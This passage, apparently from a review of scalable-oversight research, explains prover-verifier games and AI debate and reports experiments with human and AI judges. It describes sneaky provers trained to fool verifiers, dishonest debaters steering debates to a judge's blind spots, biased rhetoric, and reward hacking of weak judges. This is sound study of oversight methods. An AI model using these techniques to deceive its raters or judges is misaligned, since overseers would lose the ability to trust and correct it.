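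Instead of adding a critique, a developer can try to make the explanation itself easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model (the prover) to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model (the verifier) could check. The researchers used the small model as a stand-in for a person who knows less than the large one. Training went in rounds:

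1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

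Kirchner and colleagues describe two ideals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. For a human rater, soundness would mean a false acceptance rate of zero, even against a model trained to fool that rater. Ordinary tests of raters are much less demanding, since they measure false acceptance only on the mistakes a model happens to make.

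In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), about 70 people judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each. Training the prover only to get the right answer made it more accurate but its solutions harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors on them as on solutions from less heavily trained models. After the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

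The game also produced a model that was better at deceiving. In a pilot study, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. This result is uncertain because only ten people took part and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgments. If it holds, people became easier to fool even as the verifier got better at catching the sneaky prover, and a developer who looked only at the verifier's scores would miss the decline in people's accuracy.

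The verifier's size also mattered. The prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive text when the verifier was far too small, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool from round to round. We don't know what size of verifier would represent a lay person judging an explanation about enzymes.

The method also needs problems with known answers, and on those a developer can already reward correctness directly. A model trained this way might also write explanations that lay raters can check where no answer key exists, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of maths problems and didn't test this.

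The human judges also lacked time rather than knowledge. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, which made her father 75 instead of 45. A reader can catch this by rereading the problem and redoing the arithmetic. A reader can't check the antibiotic's effect on the enzyme this way, however clear the explanation, unless it refers them to a source such as the leaflet.

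### What legibility costs

The legibility tax may come partly from Kirchner and colleagues' training setup, in which the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. Pressure to write clearly therefore also limited how it could solve the problem. They suggested using one model to solve and another to explain. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea. Training first makes a solver as accurate as possible. A separate translator then learns to turn the solver's rough working into a solution that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which has the right answer, writes convincing solutions that reach a wrong one.

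This division of labour may not remove a problem that legibility causes among people. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders tend to drop the reasons that outsiders cannot follow. Suppose a pharmacist suspects, from the way a patient describes his week, that he is mixing up his pills, and would therefore recommend a different antibiotic. If she had to defend every recommendation to people without her experience, she might rely only on the leaflet and recommend the original antibiotic with extra blood tests, which the leaflet allows but which would be worse for the patient.

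This drawback should be small in school maths. Every correct answer has a justification that an outsider can follow step by step, and a proof can be valid even if the solver found the answer another way. A translator can therefore replace the solver's reasoning without losing anything the reader needs.

The pharmacist's case is different because her best reason depends on experience that the reader lacks. A translator could keep her recommendation and give simpler reasons for it, but a rater might then approve reasons that don't justify the advice. If the developer instead rewarded only advice that lay raters could verify, training would favor the leaflet's advice. We can't estimate the size of this effect from the prover-verifier experiments, because they used problems where it hardly arises.

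Nguyen accepts that demanding reasons outsiders can follow also makes it harder for experts to hide bias or self-interest behind a claim to special knowledge. The same applies to a model, which could otherwise defend any wrong answer by appealing to considerations that no rater can check.

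## Debate: the argument that a lay judge can decide

A rater who reads a critique often can't tell whether the flaw it describes is real. In a debate, the other side answers the critique, the critic replies, and so on until the disagreement comes down to a point the rater can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions people cannot judge directly.

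### How the game works

The simplest version has a human judge and two debaters, which can be copies of the same model:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training makes winning statements more likely.

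A developer can also train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some debates. After training, the debating model can answer questions without a debate.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters answer the question of where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater is supposed to use the strongest point available, so if Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have raised it. One line of argument between good debaters is therefore evidence about all the other arguments they could have had.

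### A debate about two resistors

Suppose Alice and Bob debate what happens to the total current from a 9-volt battery when someone adds a second 3-ohm resistor in parallel with the first. The judge has a circuit diagram but has never studied electricity. Alice correctly says that the current rises. Bob argues that it falls because resistors are like rocks in a stream, and more rocks let less water through.

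Alice names the relation that fails in Bob's analogy, because if she only offered a rival analogy, the judge wouldn't know which of the two to reject. Bob's analogy requires both rocks to lie in the same channel, but the second resistor has its own channel. The judge can check this without knowing any physics by tracing the lines on the diagram. Each resistor has a route to both ends of the battery that avoids the other resistor, so the analogy doesn't fit.

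Bob can still defend the answer by claiming that the battery's voltage falls by more than half when it supplies two paths, which would make the total current fall. Alice says that the voltage stays close to 9 volts. The judge can't tell from the diagram who is right. The judge needs a voltmeter, a trustworthy textbook or some knowledge of batteries, and without any of these, further rounds of argument may not help.

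Debaters could narrow the antibiotic question in the same way, to whether the drug slows the liver enzyme or speeds it up, but the judge would then need the leaflet to decide. Irving and colleagues accept this limit, and point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

### Why honesty should win

The case for debate has three premises and a conclusion:

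1. Any argument for a false answer contains a false step.
2. The opponent can find that step.
3. The judge can recognise that the step is false once the opponent has isolated it.
4. So a false answer loses to a good opponent, and under best play both debaters tell the truth.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, but they also give a theoretical reason to hope it does.

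The argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which problems H can settle with different kinds of help.

| Who speaks to the judge | When the judge should say yes to question q | Class of problems |
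|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H accepts q | P |
| One adviser | There is a statement x that makes H accept | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | There is an x such that H accepts whatever the reply y | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, many rounds | There is an opening such that, for every reply, there is an answer, and so on, that makes H accept | PSPACE |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

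Counting prime numbers, another example from Irving and colleagues, shows how the extra rounds help. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Alice then has to divide the total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 97 below 512 and 76 above. These add up to 173, so if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to the upper half, which actually contains 75, and Alice has to divide that half again. After ten rounds, one number is left, which Alice counts as prime and Bob does not. The judge has only had to check some additions and test one number. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

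The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It shows that for each problem in PSPACE, some fast judge could settle it with the help of two debaters, but not that a particular judge, such as a person who knows no pharmacology, could do so. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. They infer that there is some level of judging ability above which the debaters' ability is the main limit, and leave open whether people reach it.

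### False answers without a false step

A deductive argument with a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a mistake in reasoning. But many explanations weigh evidence instead, and these can mislead even if every statement in them is true. For example, someone defending the false account of the drug interaction could truthfully say that some antibiotics speed up liver enzymes.

Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that the opponent can attack overconfidence as an error. A debater could also summarize all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the pieces of evidence combine simply, as numbers do in a sum, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure it works in general.

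Ambiguous words cause a related problem. Suppose Bob says, "More resistors mean more resistance, and more resistance means less current." The first half is true if "resistance" means the sum of the resistors' values, which rises from 3 to 6 ohms. The second half is true if it means the resistance of the whole circuit, which falls from 3 to 1.5 ohms when the second resistor is in parallel. No single meaning makes both halves true. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that in six of twelve judging errors on one set of questions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

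In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. A debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. Alice could ask the copy what "resistance" meant in the first half of Bob's sentence. The copy has no access to Bob's later statements, so it can't choose the meaning that would support them.

### Errors the opponent cannot find

Cross-examination doesn't help if the opponent doesn't know where the error is. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from solving the problem another way, but can't find the faulty step. The dishonest debater may not know where it is either.

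Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is false. If the honest debater must pick one step for the judge to check and can only guess, they have a 99% chance of picking a true step and losing. The judge could instead accept the objection that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could raise the same objection against any long, correct argument.

Several theoretical papers propose ways to limit the honest debater's work. In the original theory, that work could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. In their example of a legal contract, a rater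 would see only a small, fixed number of sentences.

In theory, a single adviser can prove far more than the table suggests if the judge can question it over several rounds and choose some questions at random. But that result requires a problem with an exact mathematical definition, so it fails when some steps depend on human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that two competing debaters can still make verification efficient in that case, even when the human judgments vary at random.

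The method requires the model to write out its reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. An honest debater can then repeat the work and find the first step that goes wrong. This doesn't solve obfuscated arguments when the full argument is too large for either debater to work through.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address that case by changing what the opponent has to do:

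1. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims that would together establish it.
2. The other debater, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator can cast doubt on an argument without finding the false step. In the 100-step example, it could give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99^100). To defend the argument, the prover has to show that some of the estimates are wrong. But 99 of the 100 steps are true, so the estimates are right on average, and a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably give better ones.

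The same estimates would also defeat a correct argument. If all 100 steps are true, each estimate is off by only one percentage point, which is hard for the prover to expose by challenging a single step. Yet together these errors lower the estimated chance that the argument is sound from 100% to 37%. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the estimates barely change the conclusion.

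One way to make an argument stable is to support each step with several independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. If each of the 100 steps rests on a majority of 11 pieces of evidence, each with a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 97% chance of being sound. If the estimator lowers every 90% to 89%, that chance falls only to about 95%.

But the evidence has to be independent. Laboratory tests of the enzyme, measurements of the blood thinner in patients' blood, and hospital reports of bleeding could all support the true account of the antibiotic. If all three sources took their conclusion from the same experiment, a majority of them would be no more reliable than that experiment. According to *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't verify independence. The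 post also claims that a prover could supply evidence that passes every check a judge could run but is correlated enough to remove the benefit of the majority vote. Its author doesn't work on debate, and no specialist had checked the claim.

### Whether training leads to best play

An opponent may miss a flaw that it could in principle find. Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger debater might be able to tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Using two copies of the same model mostly ensures this, though the speaking order may give one of them an advantage.

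Training may also fail to settle on honesty. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to a debater that has gone back to lying. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also assumes that the debaters explore enough strategies during training. A model that never tries an objection can't learn that it wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose to make the result more random.

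### Flaws the judge cannot recognise

The judge needs to know less as the disagreement narrows, but it may not narrow enough for a lay judge to decide. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters reduce it to whether one statement follows from three others, all containing terms the judge has never heard. A careful judge might be able to check this from the form of the statements, just as anyone can see that if all blickets are wugs and Sam is a blicket, then Sam is a wug. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this. Checking the form also settles the dispute only if both debaters accept the three starting statements. In the antibiotic case, they disagree about a fact, and the form of the argument doesn't show who is right.

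Judges also make mistakes on points they could check. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the judge was an AI model, and 11 of the 12 errors examined on a set of logic puzzles came from the judge's faulty reasoning. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Some errors are also hard to isolate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that recognising some of them requires an independent derivation, which is much harder than checking one faulty step.

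Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. A judge who thinks that antibiotics make other medicines wear off faster may reject a sound argument to the contrary. Under the rules of debate, refuting one of the opponent's arguments is supposed to be enough to win, because debates would become very long if debaters had to answer every point. This rule is unnatural for judges, who may see a weak argument refuted and still believe the opponent's more moving one.

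*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a formal model in which the debaters always end in disagreement, so the judge has to choose between them. In this model, a judge with little ability to tell who is right does hardly better than chance.

### Two experts who disagree

A judge who can't check the disputed step is in the position that Alvin Goldman analysed in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that the novice might have:

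- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- assessments of their expertise, including credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of these, since a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens.

When two copies of one model debate, a lay judge can't use track record, credentials or incentives to choose between them, because these are the same for both. The judge could consult other models, but those may share the debaters' mistakes. The judge is left with the arguments, which a layperson is poorly placed to assess.

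Goldman accepts that a novice can learn something from how two experts argue, for instance if one answers every objection and the other ignores them. But he warns that quick and smooth answers are weak evidence of knowledge, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Training models to win debates gives them this kind of practice.

The judge of a debate does have one advantage over Goldman's novice. One of two human experts may simply be the better speaker, whereas two copies of a model should be equally skilled. If copies that argue for a certain answer keep winning, that answer must be easier to defend. This may be because it is true or because it fits what the judge already believes.

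### One judgment that decides everything

Human judgment is expensive, so a developer will want each debate to use as little of it as possible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little a judge has to read. In their main method, Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob means, the result that Alice gave for it, and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge has to read at most

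log₂(s) + 3

bits. That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The researchers say that a judge needs only about 20 bits for a question that is a million bits long. That figure is close to the minimum if the answer depends on the whole question, and longer calculations can require more. Either way, the judge makes only one simple check.

These results assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list three open problems: extending the results to weaker debaters, extending them to judges whose workings the debaters can't inspect, and finding out whether debates between real language models would be as efficient.

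Reducing a debate to one final question saves the judge work, but it also makes judging errors more dangerous, because the whole verdict can depend on that question and the debaters choose it. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of the final questions that a debate could reach, but always wrong about the other 1%. If the dishonest debater has two options at each of ten turns, it can steer the debate to any of 1,024 final questions, and the judge will be wrong about roughly ten of them. A dishonest debater that knows which ones can win nearly every debate, unless its opponent also knows and can steer away. Yet the judge would still score about 99% on a test of randomly chosen questions.

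Researchers call this judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that developers should care about the judge's accuracy on the worst questions an opponent can steer the debate to, as well as its average accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that, with current models and methods, debaters will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict what debaters can do.

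Debate theory doesn't remove this problem, because it assumes a reliable human. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving says the theory starts from a very resource-intensive procedure that consults people at many points and would give a safe answer if run in full. Debate is a way to skip most of the steps. If people make too many mistakes when consulted, even the full procedure can give a wrong answer, and a debate that reproduces that answer will be wrong too. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, names limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of such mistakes.

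Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries may help. Suppose three judges vote in the example above and their blind spots are unrelated. The majority would be wrong about only 0.03% of final questions, and the dishonest debater would have about a one in four chance of finding such a question among the 1,024 it can reach. With five judges, the chance would be about 1%.

These figures depend on the judges having different blind spots. Carro and colleagues found that when judges were copies of one model and most had the same false belief, majority voting didn't correct the error and larger panels didn't help. Lay judges who have never studied pharmacology would also share a blind spot about the antibiotic.

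## Debate: what the experiments show

Debate has helped lay people judge questions about unfamiliar subjects, but in the closest test so far they were still right only 58% of the time. Results with AI judges have ranged from clear gains to clear losses. Training models through debate has worked on maths problems, provided researchers limited how much the critic could write.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where a rater reads an explanation and no opponent points out its flaws. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easier for debate to beat, as Recchia and colleagues objected.

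### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments used questions about short stories. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a version in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters can quote the story to the judge, who knows the quotations are genuine.

Later debate experiments had better results than earlier ones. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges who couldn't see the text being debated were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 debated. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between models made judges more accurate, and more so when the debaters were more persuasive.

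A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand any sentence from it, so a debater can often settle a point by quoting the right line. But someone who has never studied pharmacology may read the decisive passage and not know what it implies. The hidden-story experiments are therefore a fair model of the antibiotic question if a leaflet states plainly what the drug does to the enzyme, but a poor one if the answer depends on weighing several laboratory results.

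Debate seems to succeed partly by finding the right passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that its advantage shrinks when the judge can see the whole text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested AI judges on tasks where nothing was hidden, such as maths and logic. On these tasks, debate did not consistently make the judges more accurate than answering alone.

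### Lay people judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran the human experiment closest to the problem of lay raters, because their judges didn't know the subject and the debaters had no special text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

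People recruited online chose the statement they believed and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. The study had 507 participants in total, spread over five experiments, and these three involved a single judge:

| What judges did | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
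|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

The gain from debate in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 judges, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%.

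The low starting point partly reflects the design. The researchers also asked about each general topic, for example whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft, and wanted about half the judges to be wrong. People mostly split this way without selection. Where they didn't, the researchers randomly dropped responses from the larger group.

The judges' changes of mind suggest that the debates did more than prompt them to guess again. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. Because most judges were wrong at first, new guesses alone could have raised accuracy. But if the 23 who switched had been a random sample of all the judges, about 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 to the wrong one.

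With a consultant, 16 of the 39 people who were initially wrong switched to the right answer (41%), and 18 of the 41 who were initially right switched to the wrong one (44%). With debate, a similar share of those who were initially wrong switched to the right answer (35%), but a much smaller share of those who were initially right switched to the wrong one (11%). The difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance, so the case for debate rests mainly on these changes of mind.

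Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit transfers to related questions, but their data don't establish this. In the third row, people answered one question before the debate and a different one after it. Their final accuracy was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers point out that it was nearly the same as the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered the debated question. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points one way to 13 points the other, and 57.6% may itself be little better than chance.

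The questions may also have been easier to settle than the antibiotic question. Each false statement had to fit a false claim about the general topic. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one debater mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, which is enough to settle the question for a reader who remembers Concorde. No specialists checked the statements. A specialist might well dispute one claim that the researchers counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

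### What judges already believe

People who started with a false belief about the general topic gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still ended up wrong. Among people whose general belief was right, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) asked judges with mainstream or sceptical views to assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which are more contentious subjects than nuclear fusion. Carro and colleagues report that debate did better than consultancy there too, but that people gained less from it than in their own experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Carro and colleagues' judges started from a lower accuracy and so had more room to improve, and each saw only one debate, while Rahman and colleagues' judges saw several.

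This matters for training because raters often share a false belief. Suppose the accuracies for the two groups in Carro and colleagues' experiment held for every question. Most raters in a large group would then be wrong before a debate if more than about 28% of them held the false general belief, but after a debate only if more than about 78% did. The experiment was too small to determine these thresholds precisely, but they show how debate could help when raters are divided and still fail when nearly all of them start out wrong.

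### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy by combining judges' votes. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. With votes weighted by the voters' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them.

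The 65.3% is clearly above chance, unlike the result for single judges, but voting may have contributed only a little. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the votes were right about 59% of the time after the debates. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of groups that were right from 45 to 47. Even with weighting, groups in which most members had started with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time.

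Discussing a debate after reading it did not measurably improve people's accuracy. When groups talked for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. Accuracy rose by about three points among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested panels of AI judges, each instructed to hold a true or false belief about the topic. When a panel's seven judges were all copies of one model, discussion lowered accuracy from 51% to 48%. When the judges were different models with different assigned personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

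Conformity probably explains some of this difference. In the panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28%. A developer who wants judges to talk before voting should therefore avoid using copies of one model. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of giving them different personalities. There were also too few human groups to show whether the same applies to people.

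### Rhetoric that changes verdicts

In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides argued in much the same style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side's arguments exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Their 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story they hadn't read and decided which of two suspects was guilty. They earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

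The researchers altered one side's arguments in one of four ways: anchoring, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. To separate the effect of rhetoric from that of truth, they sometimes altered the arguments accusing the culprit and sometimes those accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

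No single kind of change had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7 points for fallacies to 11 for extra length, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The researchers first tested the altered debates on AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one, so the average effect of such rhetoric on people may be smaller.

The 8.6 points are an average across the two speakers, whose results differed. In unaltered debates, judges sided with the first speaker 71% of the time. Altering the first speaker's arguments did not increase this (67%), but altering the second speaker's arguments reduced it to 50%. Rhetoric may mainly help a side that would otherwise lose, but this pattern is uncertain because only 72 people read an unaltered debate.

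Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, each story had a fixed speaking order and there were only four stories, so the truthful side may have spoken first in the two easier ones.

More fundamentally, the debates didn't help people find the culprit. The published figures imply that judges were right only about 51% of the time when neither side used special rhetoric. The researchers had made the task hard by pairing each culprit with the innocent person whom readers of the original story most suspected. In one story, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts were right. The opponent in a debate is supposed to expose such misleading cases, but here opponents mostly failed to do so.

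About 30% of the people who read an altered debate could say afterwards which side was biased. They sided with it less often than others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at naming the culprit. They seem to have discounted the altered side whether or not what it said was true.

The researchers also asked people about their experience of judging debates, taking part in debates and solving detective puzzles, and about their familiarity with the particular bias in use. None of these made people more accurate or consistently harder to sway. We can infer little about pharmacists from this result, because knowing how arguments work is different from knowing the subject of the argument.

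People whose explanations centred on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks, were right. Most of those who reasoned from who had the opportunity chose the wrong suspect, often citing a colonel's large pockets.

This fits the earlier evidence that readers catch errors when they can check a claim against something. But people mentioned physical evidence mostly in two stories, and it helped in only one of them. Across all the stories, people who relied on physical evidence were as likely as others to side with the altered argument.

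### Whether to trust a confident judge

If confident judges are usually right, a developer can discard low-confidence verdicts and train on the rest. The two human studies give conflicting evidence on whether this would work.

In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Judges were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 brought accuracy to 75%, but little more than a quarter of the verdicts met it. In the debates run by Liu and colleagues, fewer than half of the 107 people who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the altered argument.

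One likely reason is that the judges' confidence came from different sources. Some of Carro and colleagues' judges could feel sure because they recognised a fact, such as the existence of Concorde. Liu and colleagues' judges knew only what the debaters told them about the stories, so their confidence could reflect only how convincing the debaters were. If this explanation is right, confidence is a poor guide for a rater who knows nothing about liver enzymes. The explanation is untested, and the studies also differed in their questions and rhetoric.

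Confidence is also a bad way to compare methods. Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points without improving their accuracy, while debate raised confidence by 10 points and did improve accuracy. A developer who asked raters which method made them more confident in their answers might choose consultancy.

### AI judges that can see everything

Studies with AI judges can be much larger and can use tasks whose answers a program can check. Elasky and colleagues had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic puzzles, with access to the whole problem. In their version of debate, a critic decides for itself whether the answer is right and argues accordingly. In their version of consultancy, the stronger model defends its own answer and never has to argue for one it rejects, which makes the comparison fairer to consultancy.

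Debate helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate raised the judges' score, which weights right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The false acceptance rate, which matters more for training, fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges did not reject noticeably more right answers.

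The size of the gain depends on details such as the judge's instructions. For one of the three pairs, simpler instructions cut the gain from 14 points to 7, because the judge did better under consultancy. In programming, adding a second consultant did not match the gain from adding a critic, so the gain there was not a result of using more computing power.

The later rounds of debate contributed nothing measurable. In all three pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This result fits poorly with debate theory, which attributes the method's power to many rounds that narrow the dispute. But a critic can often refute a program with one input that makes it fail, so later rounds may have had little left to narrow in these tasks.

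Judges who saw the critic's argument were also about as accurate as the critic itself, so the developer could have got much the same labels by using the critic's verdicts without a judge. This may stop working during training, though, because a critic that alone decides the reward doesn't have to give reasons that anyone can check.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later paper by Elasky and colleagues, adds maths problems and restates the condition as a threshold, saying that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough. Five pairs of models are too few to show where the threshold lies. The 2024 study of weak AI judges also found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

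Carro and colleagues got mixed results with AI judges too. When the judges had no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. The large models could already answer most of the questions, so debate could add little. The small model's decline is more worrying because the judge in scalable oversight is supposed to be weaker than the models it judges.

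### Training models through debate

The experiments described so far test whether debate leads to better verdicts when the models have not been trained to debate. The original proposal was to train models to win debates, which rewards both better arguments and better tricks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to find that such training made judges more accurate, after an earlier attempt had produced no significant gain. It used questions about stories and assigned each debater an answer to defend.

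*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a team at Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of whether debate protects training from a weak judge. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided. The model being trained played both solver and critic, and learned from both roles.

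The judge voted eight times on each solution. If the solver won a share r of the votes, its reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
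| Correct answers | 77.3% |

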